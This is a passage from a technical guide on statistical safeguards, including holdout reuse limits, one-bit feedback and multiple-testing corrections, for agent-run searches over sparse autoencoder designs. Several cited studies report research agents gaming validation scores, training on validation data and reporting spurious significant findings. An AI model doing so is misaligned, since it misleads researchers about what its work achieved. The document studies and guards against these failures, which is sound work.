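The guarantee is that, with probability 1 − β, every answer given before the budget runs out is within τ of the true average. For m queries, this requires a holdout whose size is of the order of

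( ln(m/β) / τ² ) × min( B, √( B ln( ln(m/β) / τ ) ) )

The left-hand factor is roughly what the union bound requires for m queries fixed in advance. The rest accounts for choosing queries adaptively, and it depends mainly on B, the number of times the training average may turn out to be wrong. An analyst who rarely overfits the training data can therefore make a very large number of queries.

The constants hidden in that formula are very large. With the settings used in the proof, a team needs about 69 million holdout examples to answer 1,000 queries with a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence. At this scale, the team can get the same assurance from about 100,000 examples in total with a cruder method, which is to switch to a fresh holdout of about 10,000 examples each time the two averages disagree.

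People can use Thresholdout with much looser settings if they give up the formal guarantee. Dwork and colleagues did this in their experiment, with a threshold of 0.04. On the random data, the classifier no longer overfitted the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 0.04. In another test, the analyst still found a good classifier when 20 of the 10,000 attributes carried a little real information about the label.

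Researchers searching for better interpretability tools could use Thresholdout with the search-set score in place of the training average, because the proof allows any source for the first estimate. A tolerance of 0.04 would be enough to catch a badly overfitted probe, but too coarse to distinguish two SAEs whose sae-probes scores differ by 0.01.

### The Ladder and the Generic Holdout

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions such as those on Kaggle, where entrants submit predictions and a public leaderboard scores them on part of the test data. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin η, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again.

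This works because it limits the number of histories an entrant could see. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/η published improvements, however many submissions the entrant makes. The entrant's next submission depends on the holdout only through the history so far. A union bound over possible histories therefore replaces the union bound over candidates.

The error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly grows with the number of submissions k, but entrants get no estimate for a candidate that doesn't improve on the best so far. The guarantee is still weak for small holdouts. With 3,000 examples and 2,500 submissions, it allows an error of about 25 points even with the best choice of margin.

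The Ladder did much better in tests than its worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own margin, publishing a new score when a submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. They ran the majority-vote attack on 4,000 random labels. An ordinary leaderboard gave a strongly biased score, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance among random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original.

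A search with many agents needs one shared Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M when a participant holds M accounts, each with its own running best score. Nine agents that share findings but get separate feedback are in the same position as one participant with nine accounts.

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, go further and reveal no scores at all. The researcher states a test for each candidate, such as "accuracy exceeds the baseline's known accuracy by 5 points", and learns only whether the candidate passed. If each test has a false-positive rate of at most p, and the researcher stops after s tests or k passes, then

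P(any false pass) ≤ sᵏ × p

With k = 1, this bound is the same as the one for s candidates fixed in advance, so choosing candidates adaptively does not weaken it. Every answer before the first pass is "fail", so the researcher could have listed the whole sequence of candidates beforehand by assuming that each one would fail. On 3,000 examples, a search of up to 2,500 candidates that stops at its first pass needs a lead of 4.2 points to keep the chance of a false discovery below 5%. Allowing three passes raises the required lead to 6.6 points.

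All these guarantees apply to one trained object and new examples of the same kind, but not to the same design retrained from another seed.

### How much overfitting reuse has caused in practice

Machine learning researchers have ignored most of this advice for decades, apparently without much harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two best-known image benchmarks, which had been heavily used for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedures for collecting and labelling images, then scored a wide range of published models on the new sets.

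Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. Later models lost less than earlier ones. This suggests the cause wasn't overfitting to the old test sets, which should have affected later models most because researchers had more years of scores to learn from. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet, and the order of the models hardly changed.

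Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder than the original ones. When they chose new ImageNet images that more human labellers had matched to the category, average accuracy rose from 12 points below the original level to 2 points above it. All the images were correctly labelled, so a small change in how people collect data can affect accuracy more than years of reusing a test set.

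This is strong evidence that the progress was real, but it has limits. A harder test spreads models further apart, which by itself can produce a slope above 1 and hide a modest amount of overfitting. The researchers also acknowledge that reusing the test set might have inflated every model's score by a similar amount. The overall order held up, but some models with close scores changed places. The top ImageNet model on the old test set (82.9%) came third on the new one, and the model that had been fourth (82.5%) came first. The final candidates in an interpretability search are usually about that close.

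Kaggle contests offer a cleaner test because the site randomly splits the test data into a public and a private part. Entrants see their scores on the public part, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests. In most of them, the scores agreed closely, even after as many as 35,000 submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions in the most popular contests, the gap was at most about one point.

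The size of the test sets explains part of this. The contest with 35,000 submissions had about 249,000 public test examples, which makes the standard deviation of a single accuracy about 0.1 points. The best of 35,000 independent, equally good submissions would score only about 0.4 points above its true accuracy. Inflation of less than a point is harmless when methods differ by ten points, but AlphaEvolve's probe and the best human design for Gemini differed by only 0.11 points.

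Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had large gaps between public and private scores. Roelofs and colleagues attribute these gaps to very small test sets or to splits that were not properly random. One of these contests had about 4,000 test examples, but they were all brain recordings from seven people. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test examples, and they doubt that limiting reuse of the test set makes ordinary work much more reliable. They think differences between the test data and the data people care about may be a more pressing problem.

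Two things could explain why reuse did so little damage. Blum and Hardt note that researchers who use a benchmark only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are unknowingly running the Ladder algorithm. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods may produce too narrow a range of models to overfit to a test set's random quirks. These explanations may not apply to research agents, which can submit thousands of candidates and read their scores to every decimal place.

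### Compressing what research agents see and pass on

Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this directly in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). They suspected that successful research strategies can be described briefly. An agent may have seen hundreds of validation scores, but if a few words are enough to describe its final method, those words cannot contain much information about the validation set's random quirks. The researchers ran Claude-based agents on eight datasets, covering tables, images, text, image generation and models of human preferences.

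In the main experiment, an "explorer" agent searched for better models for up to several hundred rounds, seeing the full validation score in each round. Whenever it set a new record, a "compressor" agent described the method in at most 64 tokens, and again in at most 32. A fresh "reproducer" agent then received that description and the training data, but no validation data, code or history. One typical description listed the layers of a small image network, its learning rate and batch size, and an instruction to use no data augmentation.

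The reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 records. The result was the same for both description lengths. The three failures were on the two image classification tasks. Reproducers given an empty description only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the short descriptions did contain what the search had found. In a separate test on language modelling, 16-token descriptions preserved performance but 8-token ones did not.

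Bertran and colleagues then told the explorer only whether each attempt had beaten its best score so far, which is one bit of information. On all eight datasets, agents given only this bit did as well on the holdout as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better, so the numerical scores had apparently helped very little.

One-bit feedback also gives a much better guarantee than the original Ladder, provided that the team sets limits on attempts and improvements beforehand. With at most T attempts, the number of possible histories up to the j-th improvement is

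N = C(T − 1, j − 1)

because the first attempt always counts as an improvement. The union bound then gives a margin of

ε = √( ln(2N/δⱼ) / 2n )

where δⱼ is the share of the 5% failure chance assigned to that improvement. With 50 attempts, seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, there are about 14 million possible histories, and the margin is 4.7 points. A sharper inequality for accuracies brings it down to 2.5 points or less on the five classification datasets. The actual differences between validation and holdout accuracy were between 0 and 1.9 points.

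The overfitting mentioned earlier, at 38 of 102 checkpoints, came from a stress test designed to cause it. The agents received aggressive instructions and could read individual validation examples and their labels. For some datasets, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents soon began training on the validation data. Reproducers working from 128-token descriptions failed to match the inflated score at each of the 38 overfitted checkpoints. They failed to match the agents' score at only 6 of the other 64.

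Compression therefore detects blatant cheating well, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the winner's curse. A reproduction passes the test if it comes within 5% of the original score. For a classifier with 94% accuracy, it can fall 4.7 points short and still pass, and most gains from lucky seeds are far smaller than that. The formal guarantee for short descriptions is even looser. With 5,000 examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it allows a 32-token description to be off by about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally plausible.

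A short description also does not remove ordinary selection bias. Identifying the winner among a hundred candidates takes less than seven bits, yet the winner's score is inflated by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. This inflation is small on these datasets only because they have at least 5,000 validation examples, which keeps the noise low.

### Few datasets, many examples

The bounds and the reassuring experience with benchmarks both depend on large numbers of independent examples. SAE benchmarks have many examples but draw them from very few sources. Chanin counts two datasets in SCR and TPP, five in sparse probing and 113 in sae-probes. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) describes the same sparse probing benchmark as 35 binary tasks, but tasks from the same dataset share its texts and labelling habits. If each of the five datasets supplies seven tasks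 and results within a dataset have a correlation of 0.5, the 35 tasks provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

Suppose that a new SAE's lead over the baseline varies from dataset to dataset with standard deviation d, and that the benchmark has D datasets with n test examples each. The variance of the average lead is then

d²/D + e²/(D × n)

where e is the standard deviation of the lead on single examples. More examples shrink only the right-hand term. If d is 0.02, the average over five datasets has a standard error of at least 0.009, however many examples each dataset has. With 113 datasets, this minimum falls to 0.002.

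The best method varies between datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with ordinary baselines. The SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of baseline methods brought no consistent improvement. A search scored on a few datasets could find a design that really is better on them, and testing it on held-out examples from the same datasets would confirm that advantage without showing whether it extends to other datasets.

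A search can also overfit to the model it uses. A search on a single layer of one model, as in Chanin's comparisons, has a sample size of one for claims about language models in general. A search on SynthSAEBench can overfit to the one set of features that produces its activations, even with an unlimited supply of fresh activations.

The team should therefore hold out whatever its claim is supposed to generalise to.

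| Claim | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| This trained probe works on new prompts of the same kind | Prompts |
| This probe design works for other concepts | Whole concepts, with all their datasets |
| This SAE design is better on one layer of one model | Whole datasets, and training seeds |
| This SAE design is better on language models | Whole models, with all their layers |

For sae-probes, a team could put 60 of the 113 datasets in the search set and 30 in the holdout, and keep the other 23 for a single confirmation test at the end. Datasets on the same subject or from the same source should go in the same set, or information about the holdout will leak into the search. SCR has only two datasets, which is too few to split usefully. Models are also too few and too expensive for repeated checks, so it makes sense to save at least one for the final test.

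### Practical settings for a search by agents

The agents should have full access to the search set and as little access as possible to the holdout. This means hiding the holdout's examples and labels, which datasets it contains, and the separate score for each dataset. Telling an agent not to look is not enough. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace, so agents could reach them only through a program that returned the permitted answer. The language model behind the agent may also have seen public datasets in training. Using datasets collected after the model's training cutoff would avoid this.

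Researchers can also leak information from the holdout set. If a researcher reads the holdout scores and then edits the agent's task file, later candidates depend on the holdout just as if the agent had read the scores itself.

The best default is to report holdout results only as pass or fail, since this one-bit feedback did not slow the agents down in any of the eight tasks. Rounding scores lightly offers little protection, because Blum and Hardt's attack works as long as reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 examples. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far more precise than the attack needs.

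The number of passes matters more than the number of looks. The table shows the margin of error under the one-bit bound, in accuracy points, for a holdout of 3,000 independent examples at 95% confidence. The first candidate counts as an improvement.

| Looks allowed | Candidates fixed in advance | At most 3 improvements | At most 7 improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2,500 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 8.8 |

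If the limits are 50 looks at the holdout and three improvements, allowing four more improvements widens the margin more than raising the limit on looks to 2,500. The team has to set both limits before the search begins. The limits should cover all agents together and carry over if someone restarts the search with the same holdout.

When whole datasets are the unit, the limits have to be much tighter. Suppose a search uses the 30 holdout datasets from sae-probes and may check up to 20 candidates, stopping at the first that passes. Suppose also that a candidate's lead over the baseline is roughly normal across datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.02. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, each check needs a false-positive rate of 0.25%, so a candidate has to beat the baseline by about 0.011 on average. Detecting a true gain of 0.005 even half the time would take about 130 holdout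 datasets, more than sae-probes has in total.

With so few checks available, agents should use them only for candidates that already have a clear lead on the search set after training from several seeds. A strict limit also helps prevent agents from exploiting the score, which looser limits failed to do for Wen and colleagues' agents. When the checks run out, the team can add the old holdout to the search set, but any further checks will need new datasets.

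## Correcting a comparison for the number of trials

A team that compares designs over several training seeds usually has a p-value for each candidate. This is the chance that noise alone would produce a lead over the baseline at least as large as the measured one. The right way to correct these p-values for the number of candidates depends on whether the team wants to know if any candidate beats the baseline, which candidates do, or how large the winner's gain is.

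A search can produce good evidence that something in a batch of candidates helps, but too little to show which one. *Spectral Topological Data Analysis of Brain Signals* (2024) reports a similar result from comparing brain recordings from two groups. A single test over all frequencies found a difference, but when the researchers ran ten narrower tests to locate it, none was significant after correction for ten tests.

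### Four rules on the same ten p-values

Let R be the number of improvements a team announces and V the number of those that are false. Corrections control one of two error rates:

family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1)

false discovery rate = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The family-wise error rate is the chance of announcing at least one false improvement. Without a correction, it rises quickly with the number of tests. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) puts it above 64% for twenty independent tests at the 5% level and above 99% for a hundred. The false discovery rate is the expected share of announced improvements that are false, so controlling it allows an occasional false announcement in a long list. If no candidate is really better, every announcement is false and the two rates are equal.

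Three corrections are in common use. For m tests at the 5% level:

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/m.
- Holm compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keeps the k smallest.

Suppose ten candidates have p-values of 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.019, 0.032, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80. The table shows each rule's threshold for the first five. No rule keeps any of the others.

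| p-value | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Holm | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.0056 | 0.005 |
| 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.0063 | 0.005 |
| 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.0071 | 0.005 |
| 0.032 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0083 | 0.005 |
| Candidates kept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests, and Holm always keeps at least as many candidates as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a technical sense. One-sided comparisons with a shared baseline normally meet this condition, because an error in the baseline's score moves them all in the same direction. Benjamini–Yekutieli, a stricter version, allows any dependence but divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m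 is the number of tests. For ten tests the divisor is 2.93, and only two of the candidates above would survive.

The choice of correction changed the number of significant results in *Experimental characterisation of compilation-dependent Grover–Rudolph probability distribution loading* (2026), a quantum-computing experiment with seven comparisons. Four were significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, but only three under Holm or Benjamini–Yekutieli. The researchers relied on Holm because they had taken all the measurements in consecutive sessions on one instrument, and drift in the instrument could make the results dependent on each other. An SAE search would have a similar problem if the provider of its language-model judge updated the judge halfway through.

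Uncorrected p-values are good enough for deciding which candidates to rerun, since a false positive leads only to an unnecessary rerun. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a shortlist that will get further testing, where a few useless entries do little harm. But it limits the share of false entries only on average over many searches. An unlucky baseline score lets many worthless candidates pass together, so most of the list from a single search can be false. Holm is better for a paper that claims improvements for particular methods. Readers can apply Bonferroni themselves by multiplying a published winner's p-value by the number of trials.

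A candidate that fails a corrected test may still be better than the baseline, so it helps to report how small a difference the test could have detected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The circuits they extracted for rare and common words had different structures, but they found no reliable evidence that the underlying computations differed. They reported that the smallest accuracy difference their test had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

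### How large a lead must be

Suppose the team knows the baseline's score exactly and the noise in a candidate's score is normal with standard deviation s. A single candidate passes a one-sided 5% test with a lead of 1.64s. With Bonferroni, the required lead is 2.58s for ten candidates, 3.29s for a hundred and 3.89s for a thousand. If s is 0.008, as in the earlier example, the best of a hundred candidates needs a lead of 0.026 to pass. If all hundred were only as good as the baseline, the best would still lead by 0.020 on average.

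Correcting a p-value does not change the measured gain, which stays inflated. Shrinkage estimates the true gain, and the Bonferroni margin gives a conservative lower bound on it. If the best of a hundred candidates has a measured gain of 0.030, the team can be 95% confident that the true gain is at least 0.004, because the margin holds for all hundred candidates at once.

These figures assume that the team knows s. If the team runs three seeds each for the candidate and the baseline, and estimates s from only those six runs, the lead must be 8.6 times its standard error to pass the threshold for a hundred candidates. Few real improvements are that large. If the candidates are about equally noisy, the team can estimate s from all their runs together, which lowers the required lead to about 3.3 standard errors.

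### What counts as a trial

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses Holm's correction and treats tests as one family if the researchers could have chosen a winner from among them. They corrected across a set of interventions that they had compared with the same baseline, but did not correct their main comparison, which they had fixed in advance.

This rule makes many searches larger than they look. If a team tries 40 designs, keeps each design's best score across three seeds and five checkpoints, and reports whichever of eight metrics looks best, it has chosen from 4,800 scores. If it had averaged over the seeds, always used the last checkpoint and named one metric beforehand, it would have chosen from 40. Discarded runs also count if their scores influenced the decision to discard them, including runs that an agent stopped early because the loss looked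 bad. Runs that crashed before producing a score do not count.

The team's 4,800 scores amount to fewer than 4,800 independent trials, because checkpoints from one run share most of their random variation, as do minor variants of one design. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would carry the same risk of a false discovery. Suppose a team trains a hundred worthless candidates once each and compares them all with a single baseline run. The comparisons share the baseline's error, which gives them a correlation of 0.5. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, the team needs the same threshold as for about 45 independent comparisons. But the effective number depends on the threshold. With an uncorrected 5% test, the same hundred comparisons carry the same risk as only about 16 independent ones.

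Measuring the baseline more than once is useful even when the effective number of trials is low. In this example, the required lead is 4.3s with a single baseline measurement, compared with 3.3s when the team knows the baseline's score accurately.

Agents can make many choices without recording them as tests. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data from an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a p-value of 0.05 or less for 54% of the datasets and GPT-6.1-Sol for 88%. The highest rate among the four agents tested was 98%. An analyst who ran independent tests and reported any that passed would need about 15, 41 and 76 tests to reach those three rates.

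Some agents corrected their own p-values, but this did not solve the problem, because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data. An agent that looks at fifty analyses, narrows them to five and corrects only for those five corrects far too little.

### Candidates that arrive one at a time

The rules above need the total number of tests, which nobody knows while an agent is still searching. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) points out that later results can overturn decisions a batch procedure has already made. By then, the agent may have built several new candidates on one the procedure had accepted.

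Online procedures make a final decision on each candidate as it arrives. Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced, treats the allowance for errors as money. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) gives the rule for the wealth W after test j:

W(j) = W(j − 1) − αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) if the candidate fails

W(j) = W(j − 1) + b if it passes

Here αⱼ is the threshold for test j, which the team sets before seeing the result, and b is a fixed reward. The possible loss cannot exceed the current wealth. The team can therefore use looser thresholds if the search keeps finding improvements, but must use stricter ones after a long run of failures.

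The number of candidates kept depends heavily on the order in which they are tested. Suppose a team starts with a wealth of 0.05, earns 0.05 for each pass, risks half its wealth on every test and never sets a threshold above 0.05. If it tests the ten candidates from the table in order of p-value, smallest first, it keeps five. In the reverse order it keeps none, because the threshold has dropped to about 0.00005 by the time it reaches the best candidate. A team that expects its early ideas to be poor should risk less on each test.

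Alpha-investing controls a related ratio, roughly the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) notes that it has no general guarantee for the false discovery rate itself and proposes two procedures that do, LOND and LORD. LOND sets the threshold for test t at

αₜ = 0.05 × γₜ × (D + 1)

where D is the number of discoveries so far and the weights γₜ, fixed in advance, add up to at most 1. A shared benchmark could run one such account for all its users, as *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) suggests for public databases.

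An agent may use earlier results to choose its next candidate, but the new p-value must be valid given all earlier trials. Testing each candidate on fresh data meets this condition, while reusing the same holdout generally does not, as the previous section explained.

Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, ran simulations with e-values, which measure evidence so that a worthless candidate passes a threshold of 20 at most 5% of the time. Worthless candidates passed in 0.05% of trials when Guo fixed each one before collecting the evidence, but in 3.8% when Guo used the same evidence to pick the best of 64 variants and to test it. Testing the chosen variant on new data instead brought the rate back down to 0.06%. The 3.8% rate is below the 5% limit only because this test is very conservative.

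Two of Guo's other simulations apply to long searches. In the first, applying a valid test to each of 500 worthless candidates without an online correction led to at least one false acceptance in 99.9% of runs. In the second, the data came in strongly correlated clusters, and a worthless candidate passed 73% of the time when every row counted as separate evidence, but 1.3% of the time when each cluster counted once. SAE tasks drawn from the same dataset can be correlated in the same way.

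### Null searches

Formulas for corrected thresholds need assumptions about how the noise is distributed and how the candidates are related. A team can avoid many of these by repeating the selection where it knows there is nothing to find:

1. Train the baseline as many times as the real search had trials, with a new seed each time, and treat each run as a new candidate.
2. Choose a winner by exactly the rules of the real search, including any choice of checkpoint or metric.
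3. Record the winner's lead over the baseline.
4. Repeat all this B times.

The p-value for the real winner is then

p = (1 + number of null winners at least as good) / (B + 1)

If the real search also found only noise, its winner is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 winners, which is why the formula adds 1. This test checks whether the search found anything better than the baseline. It accounts for noise that isn't normally distributed and for noise that is correlated across checkpoints.

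With 19 null searches, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. If each search has a hundred trials, this takes 1,900 training runs, or 475 to 633 hours on one H100 with SynthSAEBench. Building the null searches by resampling 30 baseline runs would take less compute, but the result would be too lenient. Resampling can't produce a score above the best of those 30 runs, which averages 2.04s above the mean, whereas the best of a hundred new runs averages 2.51s. Fitting a normal distribution to the 30 runs and simulating from it is safer, though it brings back the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Null searches are also too lenient if the new designs train less stably than the baseline.

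New baseline seeds are not enough when an agent repeatedly reuses the same holdout, because they do not reproduce how the agent's choices adapt to the data. The team would have to run the agent again on data with no real effect. Gunsilius and colleagues made such data from two real experiments by shuffling the participants' treatment labels.

They also propose a correction that replays the agent on random subsamples of the original data. It multiplies the reported p-value by

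λ = P(agent chooses this analysis, given a p-value at least this small) / P(agent chooses this analysis)

If an agent chooses an analysis twice as often when its p-value is 0.03 or less as it does overall, the correction doubles a p-value of 0.03 to 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought false positives down to nearly 5%. It works only if the agent often returns to the same analysis. An agent inventing SAE designs will rarely produce the same one twice, so null searches work better for it.

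### What the dead salmon test covers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the same p-value formula for a different question, which is whether an interpretability method gives a better result on the trained network than on networks with randomised weights. The paper recommends making this comparison. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, with no correction for the number of brain locations tested, found activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

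In one experiment, the researchers trained probes on the language model BERT and 100 randomised copies of it to detect whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model were far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable. In a third experiment, they probed Pythia-160M for the coordinates of places. When they kept the model's word embeddings but randomised the layers above them, probes on the last layer still explained about 38% of the variance. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better.

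These tests show whether a method has found something that the language model learned in training, beyond what random layers preserve from the input. They don't show whether one method is better than another. An SAE variant no better than the baseline could easily pass, as long as both do better on the trained model than on random ones. The tests also don't correct for choosing the best of a hundred methods, unless the team repeats the whole selection process on each random network. And several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, in which case no p-value can show which is right. The paper considers this the deeper problem.

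The number of random networks determines the smallest p-value the test can produce. With 100 networks, that minimum is 0.0099, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for more than five tests at the 0.05 level.

### Comparing methods at equal effort

Comparing a new method tuned 300 times with a baseline tuned once is unfair, even after correcting for the 300 trials. Suppose the two methods are equally good, their true scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.008. The best of the new method's 300 runs will beat the baseline's single run by about 0.026 on average. About 0.021 of that lead is luck and would disappear on fresh data. The other 0.005 is a real benefit of tuning and would remain, but the baseline would have gained as much from 300 trials.

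Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. If the settings are drawn at random, a team can estimate the whole curve from the trials it has already run:

expected best of n = Σ v × [F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the distinct scores v. F(v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and F⁻(v) is the share that scored less than v. The term in brackets is the chance that v is the highest of n random draws.

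When Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a small neural network, logistic regression had the higher expected score up to about 10 trials, and the network was ahead after that. In another comparison, the best of three ways to represent words changed as the time budget grew from two hours to ten days. A claim that one method beats another may therefore hold only for a certain amount of tuning. The claim is safe if the winning method was tuned less, since tuning it more would not reverse the result, but if it was tuned more, the extra tuning may be why it won. Readers could seldom check this, because at most 10% of fifty papers from a 2018 language-processing conference reported the number of trials.

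Even with an equal number of trials, a comparison is only roughly fair. Dodge and colleagues point out that methods have different settings to tune, that one trial may take more compute than another, and that years of experience may already have narrowed the range of settings to try for an older method.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the curve's estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because the formula can draw the same trial more than once. Averaging the best score over all sets of n different trials removes the bias. For SAE research, noise is probably the bigger concern. Noisier scores make a method's curve rise faster even if the method is no better. The team can avoid this by picking each winner on the search set and plotting its holdout score, much as the Gemini researchers did in their best-of-100-seeds comparison.

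The formula also doesn't work for an agent's search, because each trial depends on the ones before it. The alternative is to repeat the entire search and compare the best scores reached at equal cost. *AgentDiscover* (2026) did this for a system of research agents on nine tasks, with two or three runs each. On five of the tasks, the system's worst run beat the best run of every competitor, which is much better evidence than one curve lying above another.

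Even when two methods use equal resources, the one better at exploiting noise can get the higher search score. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared random search with CMA-ES, which learns from earlier scores, for designing reward functions. The best search scores were 0.707 for CMA-ES and 0.610 for random search. On fresh seeds, the order reversed: the CMA-ES winner scored 0.596 and the random-search winner 0.632. Scores fell for all three CMA-ES finalists, as expected after selection on noisy scores. But they rose for all three random-search finalists, so differences between the two sets of seeds may explain part of the reversal.

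### Testing many latents within one SAE

A single SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so a researcher searching for those related to a concept also faces a multiple-testing problem, but across latents rather than candidate designs.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used shuffled labels to correct for the number of latents it compared. The latent whose average activation differed most between two groups of texts had a difference of 31.55. The researchers then shuffled the group labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference among all latents each time. These largest differences averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, which gives a p-value of 1/201.

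Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes Model-X knockoffs, which aim to identify a whole set of relevant latents. The method creates an artificial copy of each latent, with the same correlations to the other latents but no extra information about the label. It then fits one classifier to the originals and copies together and computes

Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its copy|

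For an irrelevant latent, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many of those above t are false. To keep the false discovery rate at 10%, the method uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 latents. The guarantee requires an accurate model of the latents' joint distribution. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a doubtful fit for latents that are often exactly zero.

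Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% are noise or spurious correlations does not follow, because a latent can also fail if it duplicates another, has an effect too weak to detect, or represents something unrelated to whether a review is positive.

Knockoffs also do not correct for a search over SAE designs. If a new design produced 140 selected latents instead of 129, that count would be another noisy score, and the team would still have to correct for all the other designs it had tried.

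## Fixing the test plan in advance and recording every trial

A correction for the number of trials works only if the team can count every result it could have chosen from. The team should therefore write down its final test before running it and automatically log every earlier trial.

Preregistration usually means publishing a hypothesis and an analysis plan before collecting any data. A team developing a new kind of SAE can preregister only the final test, because it doesn't know at the start which design will perform best. During the search, people and agents may try any design, switch metrics and drop ideas. When the search ends, the team freezes the best design, publishes a plan for one confirming test, and only then opens the confirmation data.

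### Evidence that the order matters

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured how much this order matters. They built experiments from real databases, such as Amazon reviews and beer ratings, by randomly assigning units to a treatment that had no effect. A language model wrote programs to estimate the effect more precisely by adjusting for each unit's history, such as a customer's past purchases. It had ten rounds to improve its program, received the estimated effect and p-value each time, and finally reported to a product team whether the effect was significant.

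Eleven language models each analysed 240 such experiments. When they searched on the full data and chose which analysis to report, they announced a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model. The researchers then repeated the study under a rule they call Lock Before Reveal, which splits the data into ten batches:

1. The model proposes a program, using only results from earlier batches.
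2. The system fixes that program for the next batch.
3. It reveals the batch and permanently records the program's estimate.
4. The model uses the new results to improve its program for later batches.

The final estimate is the average of the recorded estimates. Each recorded estimate is correct on average, however the model searches, because no batch can influence the program that analyses it. The false positive rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. The pooled rate was 6.8%, compared with 11.1% when the models searched on the full data and 7.5% when they kept their first program without searching. The test was slightly too lenient even without a search, but searching under the rule did not make it worse.

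When He and colleagues used the full data to re-analyse the programs from the locked runs and reported the most significant result, false positives rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The programs themselves were therefore not responsible for the improvement.

A team searching for a better SAE can copy that study's order but not its averaging. All the programs in the study estimated the same treatment effect, so their results could sensibly be averaged. In a method search, each batch would measure the gain of a different incumbent. The average would mix those gains instead of estimating the final winner's, so the team would need to test the winner separately.

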